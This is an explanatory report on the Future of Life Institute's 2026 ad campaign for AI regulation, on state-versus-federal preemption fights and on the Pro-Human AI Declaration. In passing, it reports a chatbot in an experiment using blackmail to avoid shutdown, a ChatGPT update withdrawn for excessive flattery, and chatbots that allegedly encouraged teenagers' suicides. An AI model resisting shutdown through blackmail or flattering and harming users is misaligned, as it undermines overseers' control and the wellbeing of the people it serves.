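# The Future of Life Institute's $8 million "Protect What's Human" advertising campaign for AI regulation

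## Who is the Future of Life Institute, and what was the fight over AI rules in early 2026?

Protect What's Human is an advertising campaign for regulating artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit, launched it on 9 February 2026 with a budget of up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. By then, federal and state politicians had spent most of a year fighting over who should write the rules for AI, and FLI had already taken a side.

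### The institute

Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Jaan Tallinn, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark founded FLI in 2014, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* entry. Volunteers ran it at first. By the time of the campaign, it had more than 35 full-time staff in the US and Europe, according to the launch press release, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026). Tegmark, an MIT professor who does AI research, is the president. Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, is the chief executive.

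FLI's stated mission is to steer powerful technologies, such as AI, away from extreme, large-scale risks. FLI's *Our history* also covers its work on nuclear and autonomous weapons, including *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film about killer drones. But most people who had heard of FLI before 2026 probably knew it for two public appeals about AI.

The first came in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not do so quickly. It did not ask for a pause on AI research in general or on products already on the market. More than 31,000 people signed, but the labs carried on training. The letter also asked governments for other measures,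 including new regulators, outside audits and legal liability for harm that AI causes. These are ordinary tools of regulation, and they are closer to what FLI was advertising for three years later.

The second appeal, on 22 October 2025, was much shorter and went further. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who laid the foundations of modern AI. Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed, so FLI could point to support from political opponents. FLI's website for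 the statement gives a total of 71,390 signatures, but its list of open letters gives 134,015.

### Who should write the rules

US federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Both are called preemption. In 2025 Congress had passed no comprehensive law on AI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) reported that more than 781 AI bills were pending in state legislatures that March. The question was whether Congress or the president should stop the states from regulating AI themselves.

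People who wanted one federal standard talked first about the cost of compliance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that it was "very difficult to imagine us figuring out how to comply" with 50 sets of rules, as Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, complained of "50 different states running in 50 different directions" and said the burden would be hardest on startups. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz made the same point at more length in a16z's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*: a large platform may have hundreds or even thousands of lawyers and can absorb the work, whereas a startup can't. (The firm makes its money by investing in startups, which is a reason to discount its enthusiasm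 but doesn't make the point wrong.)

They also cited competition with China. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the federal government to preempt state AI laws, warning that they risked "undermining America's leadership position". Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, said that "AI doesn't understand state borders" and that the Constitution leaves interstate commerce to the federal government.

Defenders of the state laws replied that Congress had nothing to replace them with. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, told the Senate that Congress had failed for years to legislate on online privacy or on deepfakes, which are AI-made imitations of real people. She said of the states, "They're the ones that are protecting children in the virtual space." Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son killed himself, wrote that without federal action,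 a ban on state laws would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". Garcia later publicly supported FLI's campaign when it launched. A group of 260 state lawmakers from all 50 states objected that a freeze would "cut short democratic discussion of AI policy in the states".

Much of the disagreement was about whether Congress should pass a national AI law before blocking state laws. Blackburn was open to a national law but wanted it to come first. At a hearing in May 2025 she said there could be no moratorium on state laws "until we pass something that is federally preemptive", according to Hendrix and Lima-Strong (2025), in *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*. Supporters of the moratorium wanted the reverse order. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had proposed the idea in 2024, and argued that a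 pause would give innovators "some breathing space" while a national market took shape. Either order could be acceptable to someone who trusted Congress to act soon, but anyone who didn't had good reason to think that a temporary freeze on state laws would leave nobody regulating AI while it lasted. Other opponents went further and thought the states should keep regulating AI whatever Congress did. Spencer Cox, Utah's Republican governor, said in February 2026 that "regulation should be left to the states".

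### The moratorium and the 99–1 vote

The first attempt to settle the matter was a provision in Trump's large tax and spending bill, which the House of Representatives passed by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May 2025. The provision would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems, except laws that carry criminal penalties (IAPP, *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*).

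In the Senate, the provision's backers changed the ban into a funding condition. States that wanted certain federal subsidies, chiefly for extending broadband, would have to refrain from regulating AI. Opposition came from both parties. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from the committee's Democratic side, lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents. FLI also opposed the provision, and had advertised on the subject before its 2026 campaign. It released a video ad on the dangers of preemption before the Senate vote, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter *Senate Rejects Ban on AI Regulation* (2025).

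Over the last weekend of June, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main advocate in the Senate, negotiated a compromise with Blackburn. The deal would have cut the ban to five years and exempted some laws, including those on child safety and a Tennessee law that protects musicians from AI copies of their voices. Cruz said that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement". Then Blackburn pulled out, citing problems with the language, and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in an amendment to delete the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July 2025, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against it.

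Opponents of preemption have cited that number ever since, but it overstates how settled the Senate was. Cruz himself voted with the 99 after his deal collapsed. Jim Steyer, who heads the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and welcomed the result, said the moratorium had looked as if it might survive just hours earlier. Many of the 99 were voting to remove a provision that had already lost, and they remained free to support a different version later.

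### December 2025

Trump returned to the subject on 11 December 2025 with an executive order, which is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. A president cannot repeal state laws this way, and Trump's order, printed as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), worked by other kinds of pressure:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws in court.
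- The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to part of their remaining broadband money, as far as federal law allowed.
- Other agencies were to look into attaching similar conditions to their own grants.
- Two White House advisers were to draft a federal law that would preempt state laws in conflict with the administration's policy.

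Like the moratorium's backers, Trump cited a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and a race with foreign adversaries. He also complained that some state laws force "ideological bias" into AI models, and singled out only Colorado, for its law against algorithmic discrimination.

The order also had a limited exemption for child safety, which became important two months later. The order directed the advisers drafting the federal law to leave state child-safety laws alone, along with state rules on data centers and on governments' own use of AI. But it placed no such limit on the task force or on the commerce secretary's list.

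Eight days after the order, on 19 December, New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. It requires developers of the most advanced AI models ("frontier models") to assess and plan for the risks of their systems, and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Alex Bores, the state assemblymember who sponsored the bill, called the signing a defeat for Trump's attempt to stop it.

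The industry had won some concessions, though. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul insisted on rewriting the bill with a weaker California law as the base, and that the sponsors then bargained some stricter terms back in. Tech:NYC, a trade group, welcomed the match with California as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy". This counts against the strong form of the compliance argument, since it suggests that states can converge without a federal order, provided each new state chooses to copy the others.

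### Utah's HB 286

Utah looked like another state that would. HB 286, by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, was also a transparency bill similar to California's. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) placed most duties on companies that had trained a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations (a very large training run) and had at least $500 million in annual revenue. Such a company would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the bill defined as risks of contributing to a single incident that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. If the company ran a chatbot with a million or more monthly users that minors were likely to use, it would also need a child-protection plan. The bill would legally protect employees who reported safety concerns.

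The maximum fines were the same as New York's, but companies had 15 days to report most incidents, compared with 72 hours in New York. These different deadlines in laws with much the same aim are an example of the patchwork. They create a real burden, though it seems a small one for a company with $500 million in revenue.

A Utah House committee voted 8–0 for HB 286 on 27 January 2026. On 12 February, three days after FLI's ads began, the White House told the state Senate's Republican majority leader in a one-sentence memo that the administration was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". The memo gave no legal argument and proposed no changes. Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026) cites a source who said White House officials had also spent about two weeks privately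 urging Fiefia to drop the bill.

The intervention surprised people because Utah is a Republican state, and the executive order had led many to expect a fight with Democratic ones. It also seemed to conflict with the exemption for child safety. Fiefia had written the bill with Adam Raine in mind, a 16-year-old Californian whose family says that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. The bill's sponsor in the state Senate said the White House had raised national security concerns, but did not explain what they were. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, doubted that reasoning from Sacks, who had pushed to loosen controls on exporting Nvidia's chips to China, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026).

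HB 286 never reached a vote in the full House, and a local advocate for the bill blamed the memo. The bill had already stalled at the start of February, before the memo arrived, but the private calls to Fiefia began around the same time. FLI, which considered the bill "relatively mild", asked in its newsletter what state law on AI, if any, the White House would accept.

### Some terms

Both sides of this dispute spent money on persuasion, and US law treats that spending differently depending on what an ad promotes and who pays for it. An issue ad, such as FLI's 2025 video against the moratorium, promotes a policy or cause without urging a vote for or against a candidate. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but must disclose its donors and may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports the AI industry,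 planned to put tens of millions of dollars into the 2026 congressional elections, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

FLI is a 501(c)(3), the tax code's category for charities, which may lobby only within limits and may not campaign in elections. Build American AI, an offshoot of Leading the Future that buys issue ads for the industry's agenda, is a 501(c)(4), a kind of nonprofit that may lobby without limit and do some election work. FLI could therefore tell people in Iowa or Maine that AI needs rules, but not whom to vote for.

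## What did the institute launch, and what do the ads say?

FLI announced Protect What's Human on Monday, 9 February 2026, and the ads started the same day on television, on streaming services and online. FLI billed the campaign as "nationwide", but on 4 March *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) still listed only Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. FLI describes the ads as the opening of a "pro-human movement for commonsense regulation", so it may have meant "nationwide" as an ambition.

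### A ceiling of $8 million

At the launch, Hardin wrote that the campaign "could spend up to $8 million" and that FLI was making "an initial six to seven figure investment in each state". Six figures can mean as little as $100,000, so the minimum FLI had promised across the five states was $500,000. By 4 March, "could spend" had become "will spend", but the figure was still "up to" $8 million.

Reporters quickly dropped the qualifier. The day after the launch, Combs wrote in *'Protect what's human'* of "an $8 million advertising blitz". At the end of March, the North Carolina news site Cardinal & Pine also gave $8 million as the total in *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to ‘protect what’s human’* (2026). It added that FLI was spending $1.2 million in that state.

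An even split of the $8 million would give each of the five states $1.6 million. North Carolina, the most populous, was getting less than that, and Maine was getting much less. While Maine's legislature was debating its 2026 AI bills, a campaign spokesperson said the campaign had spent about $210,000 on ads there and planned to spend another $110,000. The table lists these sums alongside the Census Bureau's 2024 population estimates.

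| Spending | Amount | Residents | Per resident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All five states, if FLI spent up to the ceiling | $8 million | 30.4 million | 26 cents |
| North Carolina, under an even split | $1.6 million | 11.0 million | 14 cents |
| North Carolina, as reported | $1.2 million | 11.0 million | 11 cents |
| Maine, spent and planned | $320,000 | 1.4 million | 23 cents |

Eleven cents does not buy much. If it costs $30 to show an ad a thousand times, which is a plausible price for streaming television, the North Carolina money would pay for fewer than four showings per resident. (FLI could of course show the ads more often to fewer people.)

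The state figures also make it doubtful that FLI had spent close to $8 million by the spring. If it had, about $6.5 million would have gone to Iowa, Kentucky and Michigan, or 36 cents per resident, more than three times the rate in North Carolina. If FLI instead spent between 11 and 23 cents per resident in those three states, the total for all five would be between $3.5 million and $5.6 million. This is a rough guess, since ad prices differ between markets and FLI may have favored one state over the others.

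Calculating the actual total spent would take a lot of work. US broadcasters must keep public files on the airtime they sell for ads about national political issues, and Meta publishes spending ranges for political ads on Facebook and Instagram. But each station has its own files, Meta lists spending separately for each ad, and streaming services don't have to keep equivalent public records.

There is little sign of a later phase. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) still listed the campaign among its recent projects at the start of December 2026. But in its highlights for a year of monthly newsletters, FLI mentions the campaign only once, for the issue that announced it. FLI could have kept buying ads without telling its subscribers, though it probably would have mentioned a new round in new states.

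### Why these five states

Hardin said FLI started in these states because several were considering new AI laws and large majorities of their residents already supported regulation. Even if both reasons are true, they may not explain the choice. Utah was considering HB 286 at the time but isn't on the list, and legislators in most other states also had AI bills.

All five states were due to elect a US senator in November 2026, and in every one except Maine the incumbent was retiring. FLI did not mention this, but it seems unlikely to be a coincidence. In the same announcement, Hardin complained that the tech industry's political committees were spending heavily to elect "Silicon Valley-anointed candidates", and that ordinary people's views were missing from "the 2026 election conversation". As a charity, FLI could not support anyone in those races, but it could try to get voters thinking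 about AI when candidates had most reason to listen to them.

In Maine, the campaign aimed its ads at Republican voters around Bangor and Portland. This fits another of Hardin's stated goals, to "show how policymakers are at odds with their constituents", especially those who had voted for Trump. The push to block state AI laws came mainly from Republican politicians, so Republican voters who wanted regulation could embarrass them.

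### "Hands" and "Wisdom"

The campaign's two main ads are each 60 seconds long. According to Cardinal & Pine, together they show farmers touching their wheat, carpenters at work, parents talking with their children, and children with bikes, guitars and books.

"Hands" is about work. "Our hands built America," the narrator says, describing hands that carve, shape, teach and care. The narrator says tools have always made people faster and more capable without replacing them, because no machine can be proud of its work or "teach a son right from wrong". The narrator concludes that the most important intelligence is human, and so the hands that built the country "must build what comes next". The ad closes with the text "Protect what's human, regulate AI", but doesn't propose a more specific policy.

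"Wisdom" is about growing up. The narrator asks whether the next generation will have "the friends and mentors, teachers and coaches, and first dates that shaped us", as Combs reported. The narrator also asks whether they will value their creativity when an app can imagine anything for them, and whether they will be able to think for themselves. The narrator's answer is that no machine can bring up a child, and that ordinary people should help decide where AI goes.

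FLI's February newsletter, *DoW vs. Anthropic*, described the campaign's purpose to supporters in much the same way. FLI said it wanted to engage as many Americans as possible on what AI will do to "their livelihoods, families, and communities".

### The argument

Taken together, the two ads make an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. Earlier tools made people more capable and did not replace them.
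2. AI is different, because companies are building it to replace people, both at work and in close relationships.
3. Machines can't do the most important things that people do.
4. So the public should have a say in what happens with AI, and the government should regulate it.

The ads mostly imply step 2, but Anthony Aguirre, FLI's chief executive, stated it outright in an interview with Cardinal & Pine. He said "AI is specifically being targeted as a human replacement", not only in jobs but also "as companions, as therapists, as lovers".

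Step 1 is false of many occupations. Farming employed around 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% now, largely because of tractors and other machines, so the farmers in the ads do a job in which tools have replaced more people than in almost any other. The weaker claim that remains is that machines took over particular tasks, and the people they displaced (or their children) eventually found other work because there was still plenty that machines couldn't do.

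Aguirre expects AI to break that pattern. He said that if a system can do most of what a person does, it will work "for cents per hour", even if it does the job less well, and people will find that they "simply don't have any economic value". This argument is serious and much more alarming than anything in "Hands". It depends on AI being both very general and very cheap, and the ad mentions neither condition.

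As evidence that companies intend to replace people, FLI mainly points to what they tell investors and to their announced goals. Aguirre said that replacing a large part of the workforce is "the only thing, honestly, that makes the economics make sense" for such large investments. Future of Life Institute's *Protect what's human*, a web page that asks readers to take action, adds that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Facebook have all said they are trying to build artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that can do more or less all the tasks a human can. Aguirre's argument doesn't depend on bad intentions, because a company can build a system that does a job without deciding to fire anyone, and many employers will make that decision themselves if the system costs far less than a salary.

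Steps 2 and 3 can probably both be true, even though they seem to conflict. A machine that can't teach a son right from wrong could still replace his father if the son prefers it. Aguirre said that companies build chatbots, including ones for children, "to maximize not just engagement and attention, but even emotional attachment". A lonely teenager might well prefer such a chatbot to his parents, whether or not it can raise him.

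The campaign's weakest point is the connection between its complaint and its remedy. The ads are about AI replacing people, but the measure that Aguirre called a "bare minimum" is outside safety testing before companies release an AI system, as with new drugs. Such tests might catch a chatbot that encourages suicide, but they wouldn't stop a safe, accurate and cheap system from taking a carpenter's or a teacher's job. The regulation could therefore pass without protecting viewers from the replacement that "Hands" is about.

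### No bill, no candidate, no extinction

Neither ad names a bill or a candidate, which the legal limits on charities partly explain. The ads also don't warn television viewers about human extinction, though FLI could legally do so.

FLI still considers powerful AI dangerous. Its take-action page, which has the same slogan as the ads, lists extinction among the risks, along with bioweapons, attacks on infrastructure and mass unemployment. The page also says, "We must stop the development of superhuman AI." That is a much bigger demand than "regulate AI", and it is consistent with FLI's 2025 statement on superintelligence.

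One likely reason the ads leave out extinction is that it doesn't worry most people very much. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, behind job losses and the effect on human relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Those two concerns are almost exactly the subjects of "Hands" and "Wisdom". The Seismic Foundation is an ally of FLI, and both back *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). But the finding is unwelcome to people who want the public to worry about extinction, so there is less reason than usual to suspect the foundation of slanting it.

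*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the EA Forum, describes a trial of what would get people to act on AI, which is a different question from what worries them. The research group Social Change Lab ran the trial in March 2026. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured how willing they were to act. Extinction was the least mobilizing harm, scoring 14 out of 100. This result is consistent with the Seismic Foundation's finding, but it is only indirect evidence about television viewers in Iowa, because the participants were British and saying that you would act is easier than acting.

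Frightening claims about AI can still attract attention. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel on AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail in the research paper, and it then reached 10 million views. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI could escape human control, tells strangers in bars and airports "I think we might all die", and finds that they want to hear more. But clicking on a video with "murder" in the title is a poor measure of whether someone will call a legislator.

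Leaving extinction out of the ads also makes it easier to hold a coalition together. Ben Cumming, FLI's head of communications, said AI was "the only issue" on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were fighting for the same thing. As the Inquirer points out, such allies don't necessarily share the AI safety movement's most extreme fears. A labor union that would readily back an ad about skilled hands might hesitate to back one about human extinction.

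This doesn't seem misleading, because choosing the most popular of several sincere arguments is ordinary advertising, and FLI publishes its more radical position openly. Its worry about jobs and children also seems sincere. But the choice limits what FLI can claim afterwards, because someone who agrees with "Wisdom" that people should have a say in AI's future hasn't necessarily agreed to stop the development of superhuman AI.

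### Paying creators

FLI reaches a different audience through its Digital Media Accelerator, launched in 2025, which pays creators to make online videos and other media about AI risks. Cumming told the Inquirer that the program had funded 30 projects, and its application form gives a planned budget of $100,000 a month. Over a year that would be $1.2 million, the same as the reported cost of the ads in North Carolina.

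Other groups in the movement do similar things, and some have published numbers that show why. All the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One video that it paid an established creator to collaborate on got 1.6 million. A creator's subscribers already trust that person and choose to watch, whereas people who see "Hands" during the local news didn't choose to watch it.

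FLI gives up some control in return. It wrote the script of "Hands" for a broad audience, but on its application page it invites creators to submit their own proposals on AI risk. Some videos that the movement supports discuss the possible end of humanity, while others cover tamer subjects, such as how quickly AI is improving or unexpected behavior in existing systems. The ads and the videos could give viewers quite different ideas of what FLI is worried about.

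### Megan Garcia

The campaign's most prominent supporter at the launch was Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who had also spoken out against a ban on state AI laws. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot. That October, Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, which ran the chatbot. Hers was the first widely reported case against an AI chatbot company over a death. FLI describes it as the first US lawsuit of any kind against such a company, but a radio host had sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023.

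In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's case go ahead and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. The two sides later settled out of court, so no jury decided whether the companies were responsible for the death.

Garcia has also testified before Congress and met Pope Leo XIV, according to Combs. In FLI's announcement, she said that AI "has invaded our homes and children's lives, often without parents even realizing it", and that families, teachers and doctors, not "machines designed to get more clicks for money", should care for children.

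Her case gives "Wisdom" some of the evidence that its script lacks. The ad asks in general terms who will shape the next generation, while Garcia can describe a particular boy who became attached to a particular product. Safety rules are also a natural remedy for this kind of harm, unlike the loss of jobs. But one death, or several, cannot show how often chatbots harm the teenagers who use them. Aguirre made a related point when he told Cardinal & Pine that a company could release an AI system to several hundred million people and "nobody knows whether it increases suicidal ideation". This is a good argument for testing, as he intended, but it also means that the size of the problem is uncertain.

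### Emotion and policy

One objection to the ads is that they appeal to emotion and say almost nothing about policy. This applies especially to "Wisdom", whose questions about first dates and creativity make no claim that anyone could check. A viewer learns that something precious is at risk and that regulation would protect it, but not what the regulation would require, who would enforce it or what it would cost.

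Critics of the wider movement have mostly complained about its warnings of doom. David Sacks, who had by then left his White House post and started an AI super PAC, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative view of AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was among those who blamed the incendiary rhetoric of "doomers" after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. These complaints don't apply to the ads "Hands" and "Wisdom", which don't warn of doom.

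Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit that works on fairness and accountability in AI, said that the large sums going to the opposing camps had polarized the field. On this view, policymakers now treat AI safety as a side to join or resist, while AI's effects on civil rights get too little attention. Hickok's criticism is harder to dismiss because the center endorsed the same declaration as FLI. FLI agrees that money is polarizing the debate but blames the industry's political committees.

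FLI defends the campaign by saying it "isn't anti-tech, it's pro-human". Aguirre said that FLI believes in progress and innovation, but not at the expense of people's dignity, communities or families, and told Cardinal & Pine that he enjoys using some AI systems. The script of "Hands" partly supports this, since it praises tools. But this defense doesn't address the criticism that the ads are vague.

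Aguirre also gave a better defense, that the ads are a call to action. He thinks that companies won't regulate themselves because there is too much money to be made, and that the government will act only if people demand it. If so, a 60-second ad should create the demand, and the details can come later. That is reasonable up to a point, but a politician can easily satisfy a demand for unspecified regulation with a weak law, or even with a federal law that blocks stronger state ones. The ads give viewers no way to tell a weak law from a strong one. FLI's fullest public answer, a declaration with 33 principles, came out on 4 March, after the ads had been running for more than three weeks.

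## What rules does the institute want?

The ads don't define "regulate AI," so anyone who wants to know what FLI means has to look at what its staff have said elsewhere. The simplest version comes from Aguirre, who told Cardinal & Pine that the "bare minimum" is "external testing" of AI systems before release, as with drugs.

Even that went well beyond Utah's HB 286, which would have made companies publish their own safety plans but given no outsider the power to block a release. Aguirre's main complaint about the existing system was that there was "nobody outside the company who can say, 'Oh no, sorry, that's too much.'"

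He also said "there's no testing", which was an exaggeration. The largest AI companies already published some safety results with their major models, and government institutes in the US and Britain tested some models before release. But the companies took part voluntarily, and no US agency had clear authority to block a release after a bad result.

### The comparison with drugs

US drug approval doesn't quite match what Aguirre proposed. A drug's maker is responsible for most of the testing. It pays for the trials, usually hires hospitals and outside researchers to run them, and submits the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval. The FDA checks the analysis and can inspect the trial sites, but it rarely runs trials itself. If Aguirre meant "external testing" literally, it would be stricter than drug law. It might also be easier to do. An outside group with access to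 a chatbot could run a few thousand scripted conversations to find out whether it encourages suicidal users, without recruiting any patients.

Copying what drug trials measure is harder. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a list of principles that FLI and its allies published in March 2026, says chatbots "must undergo pre-deployment testing" for increased suicidal thoughts, worsening mental illness and "other known harms". Scripted conversations can show how a chatbot responds to someone in a crisis, but not whether six months of talking to it makes a crisis more likely. Finding that out would take a large trial with real users and a comparison group.

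Testing chatbots before release would probably miss a small rise in suicidal thoughts. Antidepressants are a useful precedent. In 2004, when Prozac had been on sale for 16 years, the FDA pooled 24 trials with more than 4,400 children and teenagers and found suicidal thoughts or behavior in about 4% of those who took the drugs and 2% of those who took a placebo. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 2,300 people to reliably detect a rise from 2% to 4%, and about 160,000 to detect a rise from 2% to 2.2%. Among 100 million chatbot users, the smaller rise would mean 200,000 more people with suicidal thoughts.

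Drug regulators partly make up for this by collecting reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale. FLI has been involved in something similar in Florida. It told subscribers in *What does it mean to be "pro-human"?* that Governor Ron DeSantis had directed state agencies to work with the institute on the harms of chatbots. That work was to include a statewide form for reporting harm from AI.

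The FDA can also refuse to approve a drug, which is the part of the comparison that matters most to Aguirre. It decides by weighing a drug's benefits against its risks for a particular disease, which is why it allows cancer drugs with terrible side effects. A general-purpose chatbot has no single use to weigh, because the same system drafts emails, explains homework and talks to lonely teenagers. The declaration's clause on testing lists only harms, so it gives a regulator no way to decide how much harm is too much. Among hundreds of millions of users, some will kill themselves after talking to a chatbot even if the chatbot never makes anyone more likely to do so, and it may talk others out of suicide.

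This objection is strong against a single yes-or-no approval but weaker against approval for particular uses. (Drugs don't have a single use either, since doctors can legally prescribe them for conditions the FDA never considered.) A regulator could allow a chatbot for adults but not for children, or ask for separate evidence from a company that sells one as a companion or therapist.

AI systems, unlike an approved pill, also change after release. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it had made the chatbot excessively flattering. A test before ChatGPT's original launch would not have caught this, so a regulator would have to decide which updates need new tests. The FDA partly addresses this problem for medical devices that use AI by letting their makers get advance approval for a defined range of later changes. But nobody can recall a model once its developer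 has published the files needed to run it, because anyone can copy and modify them.

Another problem is that human trials of a drug usually take years, and an AI system tested for that long would be obsolete by the time it was released. Any realistic test would last weeks or months and would find fewer problems.

The comparison with the FDA also supports a single federal standard, because the FDA approves drugs for the whole country and companies would have good reason to object if fifty states each ran their own approvals. FLI also preferred a single federal standard, according to Cardinal & Pine. The comparison doesn't support the moratorium that Congress considered in 2025, which would have blocked state laws without creating an agency like the FDA for AI.

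Aguirre was too optimistic when he said that AI systems would be accurate and safe if the law required it. Nobody knows how to build a language model that never gets anything wrong, and a legal requirement can only keep a product off the market until someone finds a way. FLI's case for prohibiting superintelligence depends on the same point, since a ban would be unnecessary if companies could make any system safe as soon as the law required it.

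### The meeting in New Orleans

The declaration came out of a closed meeting at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans, almost certainly held on 26–28 January. FLI's copy of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* and the meeting's web page both give those dates, and Ekō, a campaign group that runs a petition for the declaration, dates the text to 28 January. Nguyen (2026) instead placed the meeting in "early January" in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, an article for The Verge.

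FLI therefore had a text, or something close to one, 12 days before it launched the ads. It may have finished the scripts of "Hands" and "Wisdom" before the meeting, but a lack of policies can't be the reason it left policy out of them.

About 90 people attended, and they didn't know who else was coming until they arrived. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The meeting's web page includes a draft of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* and lists people from the Heritage Foundation (a conservative think tank), the American Civil Liberties Union and the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, as well as AI safety researchers and Megan Garcia.

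FLI invited nobody from the big AI companies. Emilia Javorsky, who directs FLI's program on positive futures, told Nguyen that this was "a very deliberate design choice", because corporate views tend to take over such meetings. FLI did include executives in 2017, when it gathered them with AI researchers at Asilomar, California, to write 23 principles. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the principles, including one that AI developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. All three now lead companies that compete to build the most powerful AI, so it isn't surprising that FLI has turned to laws.

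According to Nguyen, 94% of attendees approved even the least popular principle in the declaration, which implies only about five dissenters. That is impressive for such a mixed group, but FLI chose the guests and left out the people most likely to object. The coalition had also worked on the text at several workshops, as Hardin wrote, so it had time to drop anything divisive.

The principles were a joint product, but FLI wrote the preamble itself. The preamble's main idea, that companies are running a "race to replace" humans, is also the framing of the ads. Aguirre used the phrase in *Keep the Future Human* and, according to Richardson, to open the meeting.

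### The 33 principles

| Theme | Principles | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | Off-switches for powerful AI; no race to superintelligence |
| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | No AI monopolies; no government bailouts of AI companies |
| Protecting the human experience | 7 | Safety tests for chatbots; labels on AI-made content |
| Human agency and liberty | 6 | No legal personhood for AI; a right to delete personal data |
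| Responsibility and accountability | 7 | Liability for defects; independent safety standards |

The clause on superintelligence repeats the conditional ban from FLI's October 2025 statement almost word for word.

Powerful AI systems would also need "mechanisms that allow human operators to promptly shut them down". That is easy to arrange for a chatbot in a company's own data center. A related clause is much harder to meet, because it rules out designs that let a system resist shutdown, copy itself or "autonomously self-improve". This might already restrict how AI companies work, depending on what "autonomously" means. According to Richardson, Aguirre told the meeting that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, could write and improve its own code. In September 2026 Mark Brakel, FLI's director of policy, called for immediate limits on "recursive self improvement", which means using AI to build better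 AI.

The declaration says companies must not exploit children through "emotional attachment or leverage" or deprive them of experiences they need to develop. These are the clauses closest to "Wisdom".

The liability clauses look most like actual law. Developers and the companies that deploy their systems would be liable for defects, for misrepresenting what a system can do and for "inadequate safety controls". Time limits on lawsuits would allow for harms that take years to appear. Executives could face criminal penalties over prohibited products aimed at children, or over catastrophic harm. Liability would work alongside testing, as it does with drugs. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that FDA approval of a drug's label did not protect its maker from a state lawsuit over inadequate warnings.

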